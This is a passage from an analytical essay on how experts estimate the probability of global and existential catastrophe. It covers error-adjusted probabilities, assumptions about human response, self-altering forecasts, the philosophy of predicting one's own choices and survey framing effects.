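| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
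| Surveys weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

They rate one person's opinion as more rigorous than the doomsday argument, which seems right, since a person can at least consider the dangers themselves. But they rate methods rather than individual studies. Their category of extrapolation and simple models includes Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work on human survival, which sets a useful limit. It would also include the terrorism calculation, which is little more than an exercise, so both would rate "low" for rigour.

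Baum noticed that the methods rated highest for quality are the hardest to use. In his reply, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarises it, he says there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". He adds that a number isn't always necessary, because an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but maintain that researchers could easily do better on both quality and ease of use. The two positions are compatible, because explaining one's reasoning and stating one's uncertainty take little effort, even if building a good model of nuclear war takes a great deal.

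### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Even a rigorous calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of catastrophe has two parts:

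P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A calculation can supply only this probability, because it can't fully account for its own errors.

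Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The first part of the formula comes to just under 10⁻⁹ and the second to 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, or about 100 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise calculation based on the same argument would make no practical difference.

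A one in 1,000 chance of serious error is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they scrutinized all of them as closely as the leading ones. They divide the possible errors into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Or the arithmetic may be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wrote that with an annual risk of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is 1 in 200 million. The correct figure is about 1 in 485 million, though the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

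Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, without accounting for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, which still supported the conclusion that the risk was very low.

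Independent arguments reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any produced there would quickly evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic ray collisions would already have produced similar black holes without doing harm. If they could lose their charge, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

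If an estimate of one in a billion contains an undiscovered error, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. With an estimate of 30%, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The formula therefore has little effect on large estimates such as Ord's one in ten for AI, which already consist mainly of judgement.

Allowing for the chance that the argument behind a figure is unsound greatly affects the terrorism figure of 3 in a billion, because there is a good chance that the line doesn't continue straight for another seven powers of ten. The limit from human survival is much less sensitive. If there were a 1% chance that the argument for it is unsound, and natural causes would then have a 1% chance of ending humanity in a century, the limit would rise only from 1 in 8,700 to about 1 in 4,700.

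The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that there is usually very little basis for choosing its value. In the example above, raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would make the final answer ten times higher. For the smallest risks, the answer therefore depends mainly on somebody's judgement, even after a careful physical calculation.

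## Finding what human response a figure assumes

Anyone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 must assume something about what people will do before then. A business-as-usual estimate assumes that they go on reducing the danger about as much as they do now. An all-things-considered estimate allows for the further efforts they may make. Ord has given both, and his business-as-usual figure is twice his all-things-considered figure.

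These estimates depend so much on human behaviour that one can question whether they describe a hazard at all. A bomb or an engineered virus does harm only if somebody makes it and then uses it or loses control of it. That depends on governments, companies and scientists, who have not yet made most of the decisions that matter. On this argument, a probability of catastrophe this century is a judgement about how people will collectively respond to the danger, not a physical fact like the half-life of uranium.

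### Who makes the argument

In an article published just before *Our Final Century* came out in 2003, Rees imagined aliens watching the Earth for the next hundred years and asked whether they would see it fall silent or stabilise. He wrote that the answer would "depend on how humans handle new technologies". In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he said his 50-50 odds indicated that he was "very open-minded" about whether the situation would improve or end in some kind of catastrophe. That sounds more like an admission that he didn't know what people would do than a measurement.

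Nearly ten years after the book, Rees told Gizmodo that his odds were "about the same". In June 2017 the publisher David Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked him how he had calculated them. Rees replied that "we can't really calculate it", but he still put the risk of a very severe setback to civilisation this century at 50% or more. He also told Hulme that the planet's future now depends more on what people do than on nature, which still leaves nature some part in it.

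Ord is more explicit about what his figure includes. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his one-in-six figure is "not a business as usual estimate", because he expects people to respond to the dangers. But he separates the scientific numbers in his book, such as the chance that an asteroid of a given size will hit the Earth, from his own estimates of what would follow. He thinks readers can rely on the scientific numbers, so he treats only part of the subject as guesswork about what people will do.

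Beard and colleagues write that existential risk "cannot be studied in a vacuum", since even assessing the risk can change it, for example by persuading people to take more precautions. They consider this a common difficulty in risk analysis and do not try to solve it, but they still want numbers because people have to decide which dangers to work on first. They say a global catastrophe usually combines a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage worldwide and a failure to take adequate precautions. An asteroid could trigger a catastrophe without human involvement, but the spread of the damage and the lack of precautions would depend on people.

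None of these authors says that the estimates are only about human behaviour. That stronger claim goes beyond anything they wrote.

### Asteroids compared with human-made dangers

Gravity and a few much smaller forces determine an asteroid's orbit, so astronomers can calculate it without considering what people believe. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) called asteroid impacts one of the few threats that scientists can quantify, and added that the annual risk is the same now as it was for the Neanderthals.

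The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can fall without anyone moving the asteroid, as happened with 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent a formal warning to the UN's space office, using a procedure that had existed for more than a decade but had never been needed, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. The asteroid had been on a harmless path all along, and the 1% reflected what astronomers did not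 yet know about that path.

Rees quotes President Kennedy's reported view that the odds of catastrophe at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis were "between one in three and evens". Kennedy was judging what Khrushchev, the two armed forces and he himself might do. Rees estimates that in any year of the Cold War a nuclear catastrophe was about 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact. He says an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives about once in ten million years, so the nuclear risk would be about one in 1,000 a year, or 4.4% over 45 years. Kennedy's odds for a single crisis were more than seven times that 45-year figure. The leaders faced that crisis only once, so no later observation can settle which figure was nearer the truth.

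Engineered pandemics, AI and war between great powers also depend on human acts. Somebody has to make the pathogen, and Ord's estimate for AI starts with the chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity. Wiblin and colleagues report that Ord attributes more than one percentage point of this century's existential risk to great-power wars, at least 50 times his total for all natural dangers.

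Natural disease is harder to classify. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups it with the human-caused threats because its spread depends heavily on how people interact with one another and with their environment. The damage also depends on how people respond. Rees points out that English villages kept functioning when the Black Death halved their populations, but he feared that a modern society might break down as soon as its hospitals overflowed, even if far fewer than 1% of people died. COVID-19 later overwhelmed hospitals in several countries without causing such a breakdown, which suggests that Rees was too pessimistic about the response.

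### Deflecting an asteroid

Even the chance of an asteroid impact depends partly on human decisions once people can prevent one. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that posed no danger to the Earth. The collision cut about half an hour from the time Dimorphos takes to orbit a larger asteroid.

For an asteroid of that size, the chance that it is on course for the Earth therefore no longer quite equals the chance that it will hit. Astronomers base published impact probabilities on where the object will go if nobody interferes with it. If 2024 YR4 had been on a collision course, space agencies would have had more than seven years to try to deflect it, and governments could have evacuated the area at risk.

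Rees gave the Academy of Achievement a similar example, in which astronomers find an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 2100. He thought people would start work at once on deflecting it or reducing the damage, rather than wait 50 years for better technology or hope that it would miss. If he is right, and the work had a good chance of succeeding, the all-things-considered probability of an impact would be well below 10% from the day of the announcement, even though the asteroid's orbit had not changed.

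This reasoning doesn't extend to the largest asteroids. According to Ord, none of the proposed methods of deflection would work on one big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has roughly a quarter of a million times the mass of Dimorphos, if they are equally dense. People could still prepare for the impact by stockpiling food.

People have responded to the danger from the largest asteroids by searching for them. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Members of both parties in the US Congress then supported a search. The physicist Mark Boslough (2016) wrote that astronomers would already have discovered any 10-kilometre asteroid on a collision course. The search greatly lowered the estimated risk by finding that none was coming, although it didn't make the Earth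 any safer from an asteroid too large to deflect. It is a good example for the argument that people deal with dangers once they understand them, but it was an unusually easy case, because the search was cheap enough for one country to carry out and hardly anybody had a reason to oppose it.

### Separating the response from the danger

A simple formula separates what someone believes about the danger from what they believe about people's response to it. Let *q* be the chance that people make a serious response. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *b* the risk if they don't. The total risk is then:

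P = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*

Suppose two people agree that the risk is 1/12 with a serious response and 1/3 without one. One thinks a serious response is likely and sets its probability, *q*, at 0.8, which gives a total risk of 0.8 × 1/12 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 13%. The other sets *q* at 0.2 and gets 28%. The second estimate is more than twice the first, even though the two people agree about the dangers themselves and differ only on how likely a serious response is. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

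Tickell's disagreement with Rees seems to have been of this kind, since Tickell had more faith in people's good sense. He also thought that, for environmental problems, "a catastrophe or two" might have to happen before governments took radical action. Ord similarly expects near misses to alert people to the risks as AI and biotechnology mature. Rees is less hopeful about learning this way, since even one event with the newest technologies might be too many. One of the main questions people would have to settle before they could agree on *q* is whether the first serious accident is likely to be a warning or the catastrophe itself.

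The formula can also be written as P = *b* − *q*(*b* − *a*), which makes it easier to see when the response matters. In the example, *b* − *a* is 1/4, so raising *q* by ten percentage points lowers the total by 2.5 points. If astronomers found a 10-kilometre comet a few months before it was due to hit, *a* and *b* would be almost equal, and optimism about human cooperation would hardly change P.

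Two people who compare their values of *q* also need to agree on what counts as a serious response. Rees told Hulme that people would try to regulate dangerous new technologies but would be "ineffective". He contrasted this with the 1970s, when the first scientists to combine DNA from different organisms agreed on a moratorium and kept to it. The field is now worldwide and under strong commercial pressure, so he expects similar controls to fail. Rees's total risk is the same however a serious response is defined, but his *q* is not. If it means a sincere attempt, his *q* is high, but his *a* is not much lower than *b*. If it means a successful attempt, his *q* is low.

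A response can even increase the danger. According to Wiblin and colleagues, a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good to have. Rees worries that if nations tried to cool the planet by putting reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere, they might disagree about the temperature they wanted, and that the warming would return quickly if they stopped. In cases like these *a* could be higher than *b*, and someone very confident that people will be willing to act should then give a higher estimate.

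### Business as usual or all things considered

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord compared his business-as-usual estimate of one in three to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one bullet, which leaves his estimate of one in six, and thinks they could essentially remove both if they made a serious, well-organized effort. In *The Precipice*, he explains that he didn't use the higher figure because it would have overstated the chance that a catastrophe will happen.

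It is tempting to conclude that Ord gives a serious response a 50% chance, but his two figures don't imply that. They fix *b* at 1/3 and P at 1/6 and leave *a* open. The total risk for different values of *q* and *a*, with *b* at 1/3, is as follows:

| Chance of a serious response (*q*) | Response removes all the risk (*a* = 0) | Response cuts it to 1/12 | Response cuts it to 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
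| 20% | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| 80% | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 8% | 17% |

Different assumptions can produce Ord's estimate of one in six, or 17%. He might think there is an even chance of a response that removes the danger completely, or he might be certain of one that halves it. If *a*, the risk with a response, were 1/12, then *q*, the chance of that response, would have to be two thirds. If *b*, the risk without a response, really is 1/3, his figures imply only that *q* is at least 50%.

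Ord also finds "business as usual" hard to define. When Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, asked whether it meant continuing roughly what people do now or doing nothing at all, he said continuing. But continuing could mean keeping efforts at today's level or increasing them at today's rate. If spending on prevention were growing by 5% a year, it would be about 50 times as high after 80 years under the second reading as under the first. An all-things-considered estimate avoids this ambiguity because it is a best guess of the chance that something happens, which Ord says is what a probability normally means. Its drawback is that the author must guess whether people will follow the author's own advice.

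Beard and colleagues instead generally treat risk assessments as business-as-usual estimates, although they suspect that this usually overstates the future risk because it leaves out improvements in technology and government. Their convention makes studies easier to compare, and it suits a government that wants to know how much a new policy might achieve. But Ord's one in six already includes the effect of further efforts to reduce the risk. A reader who took it as a business-as-usual estimate, and halved it to allow for those efforts, would get one in twelve and count the same response twice.

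Neither of Ord's figures is enough by itself to work out the value of prevention. He suggested in the interview that the headline figure should perhaps be one in three, because that is roughly how much risk people could remove by doing everything they could instead of carrying on as they are. This depends on his belief that the best possible response would remove nearly all of the danger. If it could only bring the risk down to one in 12, the reduction would be at most 25 percentage points.

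Some estimates depend on one decision instead. Geoffrey Irving's 50% for AI, mentioned earlier, applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. A person who agreed with him, but thought there was a 40% chance that anybody would build one, would put the risk from superintelligence at 20%. Quoting the 50% without the condition would imply that somebody will build one.

### What the surveys asked for

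Participants in the 2008 conference survey gave their "best guess at the chance" of disasters before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention no instruction to assume business as usual. Taken literally, a best guess at the chance of an event is an all-things-considered estimate. But participants may have assumed business as usual anyway, since Ord says people often think estimates like his describe what will happen if everyone carries on as before.

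The questionnaire also asked participants what they would recommend to policymakers. Several called for nuclear disarmament, and one proposal was for a global body on catastrophic risk modelled on the UN's climate panel. A participant thinking about such proposals might well have estimated the risk without them. If some participants did this while others allowed for reforms they expected, the median of 19% for extinction combines answers to two different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives no way to separate them.

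The 2022 tournament invited all-things-considered estimates more clearly. Participants estimated the chance that an event, such as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, would happen by a given date. To be accurate, they had to allow for anything that could affect the event, including vaccines, treaties and safety research. Superforecasters have plenty of practice at this, because forecasting politics largely means predicting what people will do. Some participants certainly included a human response in their forecasts, since those who were less worried about AI were more confident that people would regulate dangerous systems or decide not to use them.

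The tournament's medians are therefore more comparable to Ord's one in six than to his one in three. However, the medians are for extinction and Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, so they would cover different outcomes even if their assumptions about human response matched.

### What physical facts still decide

If a serious response lowers the risk, P must lie between *a* and *b*, whatever the value of *q*. Physical facts partly determine *a* and *b*, and some of the main disagreements in the field are about these facts.

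Nuclear winter is the clearest example. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, but scientists disagree about how much soot would form and how widely it would spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues had predicted less soot, and so milder effects. Better knowledge of diplomacy wouldn't settle this dispute, so two people can agree about how likely leaders are to start a nuclear war and still disagree about the total risk. If both put the chance of war at 20%, but one gives the war a 5% chance of ending civilisation and the other, who expects less soot, gives it 0.5%, their totals are 1% and 0.1%.

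The danger from climate change depends both on how much carbon dioxide people emit and on how strongly the climate reacts to it. When Ord wrote his book, the UN's climate panel gave a two-thirds chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. That left about a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C, and he says a lot of the existential risk came from that possibility. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an even more extreme one, from a model in which low-lying clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8°C. People can control whether carbon dioxide reaches that level, but not how the clouds would respond.

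Occasionally a physical finding can rule out a danger however people behave. Ord wanted to know whether burning fossil fuels could start a runaway greenhouse effect, which would evaporate the oceans and end all complex life. He found a study concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could do this unless the sun were brighter or the Earth closer to it. If the study is right, *a* and *b* are both zero for that route to extinction. Ord was reluctant to rely entirely on one paper and noted that some models still allow a less extreme version, with about 40°C of warming.

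Physical facts can also change *q*, because people may respond more strongly to a danger that turns out to be severe. Rees's "pessimistic guess" in 2014 was that efforts to replace fossil fuels would not gain traction over the next 20 years. He kept this separate from the scientific uncertainty about how much water vapour and clouds amplify the 1.2°C of warming that doubling carbon dioxide causes by itself. He thought that if the amplification proved strong, there might then be pressure for "panic measures" such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

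A link of this kind changes the total risk. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be severe or mild. The risk without a serious response is 1/2 in the severe case and 1/6 in the mild one, and a response cuts either risk by three quarters. If *q* is 0.5 in both cases, the total risk is 21%. If people respond with a chance of 0.8 to the severe danger and only 0.2 to the mild one, the average *q* is still 0.5 but the total risk falls to 17%. An author who combines an average view of the danger with an average view of the response will overestimate the risk if people tend to act when it matters most, and may underestimate it if the worst dangers arrive with the least warning.

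Both *a* and *b* still depend partly on human behavior. The risk without a serious response includes the chance that a leader orders an attack or a laboratory worker makes a mistake, and deaths from a nuclear winter would depend partly on whether countries shared their food. For engineered pandemics and AI, every part of the estimate depends on human decisions, and the argument about collective response is strongest there. But different assumptions about that response can't explain the whole spread of published figures. With *a* at 1/12 and *b* at 1/3, someone certain of a serious response would still put the risk at 8%. MacAskill put existential risk this century at 1%. To reach that figure from Ord's one in three for business as usual, someone would have to be at least 97% sure of a serious response, even if the response removed the danger entirely. Someone who reports 1% more likely thinks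 the dangers themselves are smaller. Thorstad's doubts about engineered pandemics, for example, are partly about whether advances in biology will ever give anyone the means to destroy humanity.

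## Whether humanity's future choices can be given a probability

If the chance of catastrophe depends on what people decide, publishing an estimate of it may change it, because people may act on the estimate. Some philosophers also hold that a person who is still deciding whether to do something can't sensibly give a probability to doing it. If the same were true of humanity, nobody could sensibly give a probability to its future decisions.

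### Forecasts that change the risk

A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people act on it. Suppose a trusted institute publishes a probability *p* of catastrophe this century, and people work harder to prevent it when *p* is higher. Let *f*(*p*) be the true risk once people have acted on the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if *p* = *f*(*p*).

Take the made-up response *f*(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.8*p*, for published figures from 0 to 30%:

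| Published risk | True risk after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 6% |

If the institute publishes a risk of 30%, people become alarmed and act, and the risk falls to 6%, but if it publishes 0%, they do nothing and the risk is 30%. When it publishes *p*, the actual risk is 0.30 − 0.8*p*, so the forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.30/1.8, or about 16.7%. It is a coincidence that this equals Ord's estimate of one in six.

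Economists debated this problem long before anyone applied it to extinction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change how people behaved. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. An accurate public forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits, as a probability does, and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

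Simon's argument can be shown on a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch that diagonal.

The argument fails if a small change in the published figure can cause a large change in what people do. Suppose governments act only when the published risk is at least 10%, and their action cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Publishing a figure below 10% leaves the risk at 20%, and publishing 10% or more brings it down to 2%, so no published figure can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that otherwise well-behaved model economies may also have no correct prediction, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

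Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can handle sudden changes in how people respond to a forecast by choosing their figures partly at random. In the example, an institute could publish 9.9% about 44% of the time and 10% otherwise, and the average risk would then match the average forecast. But this accuracy holds only on average over many cases, and Perdomo's method learns the response from repeated trials, while humanity goes through this century only once.

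Repetition would also help a forecaster who replaced each forecast with the risk that resulted from it. If the institute in the first example did this, starting at 30%, its forecasts would run 30%, 6%, 25%, 10%, 22% and gradually settle at 16.7%. If people responded a little more strongly, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.30 − *p*, the forecasts would alternate between 30% and 0% forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine-learning models that companies repeatedly retrain on new data: the process settles if the model doesn't affect the data too strongly. An institute forecasting extinction couldn't use this method, because it could never observe the true risk that followed each forecast.

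Some forecasts make themselves true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, contrasts traffic jams, where drivers avoid roads they expect others to use, with bank runs, where people do what they expect others to do. If everyone behaves as in a bank run and believes the forecaster, even a groundless forecast can come true. Arms races may work this way, since publishing a high risk of war could lead governments to arm, which would raise the risk. A forecast of either 5% or 40% might then prove accurate if published, so accuracy would give no reason to prefer one. For questions whose answers affect the outcome, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes reporting a range calculated by a rule fixed in advance, so that the forecaster cannot choose which future to bring about.

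Even when an accurate figure exists, the forecaster has to know how people will respond to find it, including how much they will believe the forecast. If people in the first example responded half as strongly as the institute expected, publishing 16.7% would leave the risk at 23.3%, and the accurate figure would be 21.4%. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that a forecaster who knows the reaction exactly can fully correct for it, but that uncertainty about the reaction generally makes the best forecast biased.

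Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse by encouraging them to publish inaccurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from the probability that results from publishing it. One common rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, an institute that published the accurate 16.7% could expect a penalty of 0.139. If it published 26.9%, people would cut the risk to 8.5%, and the expected penalty would fall to 0.112 because the outcome would be easier to predict.

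The exaggerated forecast would also leave people safer. Perdomo similarly warns that an accurate forecast can be undesirable, because it may match a bad outcome that a different forecast would have prevented. Accuracy and prevention do conflict here, but exaggeration works only while people believe it, and an institute caught exaggerating would have less influence the next time.

This matters only to the extent that people respond to published estimates, which nobody has measured. If the 0.8 in the example were 0.01, the accurate figure would be 29.7%, and the institute could ignore its own influence. One philosopher's book or one forecasting tournament probably has a small effect on the total risk, but a warning that the major governments jointly endorsed might have a large one.

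Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by giving separate estimates of the risk with and without a serious response. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), this requires that the forecast have no further effect on the outcome once the response is known. Publishing the two estimates may then make a serious response more likely without making either estimate wrong. But one of them will always remain untested, because people will either respond seriously or not.

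### A warning that people heeded

Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Specialists warned that banks, power grids and other essential systems might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and when the new year came there were only scattered, mostly minor failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the specialists had exaggerated the danger.

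The quiet new year did little to show whether the warning was right, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone had thought the warning equally likely to be right or wrong. Suppose also that the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing serious disruption if the warning was right, and that there would be no disruption if it was wrong. A quiet new year should then lower that person's probability that the warning was right from 50% to about 49%. If nobody had made repairs, and a correct warning had meant a 90% chance of disruption, a quiet new year would have lowered it to about 9%.

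*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same problem in elections. If a prediction market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have made the candidate's supporters complacent and pushed the other side to work harder. Election records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what would have happened without the forecast.

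Italy and some other countries prepared much less for the computer problem and still had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But those countries could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so the comparison is imperfect. Even an imperfect comparison like this is impossible for a danger to all of humanity.

Engineers could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system and seeing whether it failed. Researchers can similarly study pathogens and soot from fires, but they can't run an experiment on the collapse of civilisation. If humanity reaches 2100 after a large effort to reduce the risks, its survival will be weak evidence about whether the high estimates were right.

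### Predicting one's own decision

The second difficulty comes from decision theory. In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that people who are choosing between actions do not assign probabilities to those actions. The philosopher Isaac Levi later defended this view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, someone deciding between red and white wine should not believe they are 70% likely to choose red.

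Spohn's simpler argument is that such a probability would be useless. A diner who prefers red wine should order it, whether they had thought themselves 70% or 10% likely to do so.

His other argument relies on the definition of probability as a betting rate. Rabinowicz illustrates it with numbers that fit the wine case in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Suppose the diner prefers white but would switch to red for a gain of more than £4. A bet on red that costs £10 and pays £15 offers a gain of £5, so the diner takes it and orders red. A bet that costs £4 and pays £6 offers a gain of £2, so the diner refuses. In both bets the price is two thirds of the prize, so someone betting on an ordinary event would take both or neither. The diner considers only the gain, and so has no betting rate for red and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for it.

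Levi argues that rational people would pay up to the full prize for a bet on the option they prefer, because they can make sure of winning. If their betting rate is their probability, they must be certain that they will choose that option. But Levi holds that an option someone is certain not to choose is no longer available to them, so the principles of rational choice would have no options left to rule out. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007), his reply to Rabinowicz, says that such probabilities are useless for deliberation, though not incoherent in themselves.

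Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, because offering a bet can change the chance of the event. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, saying that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He adds that people usually have good evidence about their own choices, such as what they chose before. Someone weighing two job offers may reasonably think they are more likely to accept one after that university raises the salary by $10,000, even though they have not yet decided. Rabinowicz also thinks that probabilities for one's own choices are useful, because people can save time by giving less thought to unattractive options that they are unlikely to choose.

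*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrow version that applies only to the person choosing, and only while they are choosing. They compare deliberation to a car's navigation system recalculating a route. The old route may still be in its memory, but the driver should wait for the new one. They think much of the dispute is about what words such as "credence" and "agent" mean.

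Rabinowicz and Hájek seem right that people can have probabilities for their own choices. Levi's weaker claim, that such probabilities give little help in deciding which option is best, is harder to dismiss.

### From one person to humanity

Even if Levi is right, his argument doesn't rule out a probability for humanity's choices. He allows people to predict what others will do and what they themselves will do later. Most of the decisions that will determine whether humanity survives this century are other people's future decisions, and some of those people have not been born yet. Nobody deliberates on behalf of humanity as a whole. If humanity counted as a single agent, the thesis might seem to apply to it, but Hájek considers the thesis especially implausible for groups.

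People forecast one another's choices every day. Election forecasters give probabilities to the combined decisions of millions of voters, each free to vote either way. These forecasts are useful even though they can affect the result. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that voters who see the polls may move towards the leading party or towards one that is behind.

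Free choice may limit such forecasts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that full information about a free person would not always be enough to predict what that person would do. If this is true, nobody can be certain what humanity will decide, but people use probabilities when they are uncertain.

The lack of evidence is a greater obstacle. Election forecasters can ask voters how they intend to vote and test their methods against many past elections. Nobody can poll the governments of 2080, and no earlier century faced the same technologies. A probability for humanity's choices makes sense, but it rests on far less evidence than a probability for next month's election.

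The philosophical argument has more force for people whose own decision could change the outcome. Rabinowicz points out that if people have no probabilities for their present options, they also have none for any event whose probability depends on those options. Suppose a president is deciding whether to order a nuclear attack and puts the chance of global catastrophe at 50% with the order and 1% without it. If the president also put the total chance at 5.9%, it would follow that the president had a 10% chance of giving the order:

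(0.059 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.10

On Levi's view the president can't have that 10% while deciding, and so can't have the 5.9% either.

Taken strictly, this would apply to almost everyone, because nearly any decision might change the risk slightly. But the thesis still allows a probability for each possible choice, and the total probability must lie between the lowest and highest of these. If a scientist's choice could only move the risk from 10% to 10.0001%, the scientist can use 10% with negligible error. The president's risk estimate ranges from 1% to 50% depending on whether the president orders the attack. The president should compare those two figures when deciding, because the total of 5.9% doesn't help with that choice.

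People in such positions can also go wrong by treating a prediction as a fact beyond their control. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that nobody's efforts can change. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever they do, and can only plan around it. Someone who trusts a friend's confident prediction that they will adopt a child still has to decide whether to adopt. An estimate that includes governments' future choices differs from the genetic risk, at least for those governments. A government that didn't try to regulate a dangerous technology because it expected to fail would be treating its own decision as something it could not change.

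## Allowing for the wording of the question and the way answers are combined

People with the same beliefs about the future can give very different numbers depending on the wording of the question. In an extreme example, the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When they asked for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they asked people from the same sample for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million.

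### Percentages and "1 in X"

The second survey differed from the first in two ways. The organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a person's 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked participants to fill in the X in "1 in X". According to figures titotal quotes from the organisers' report, the median estimate for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than in the first survey. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

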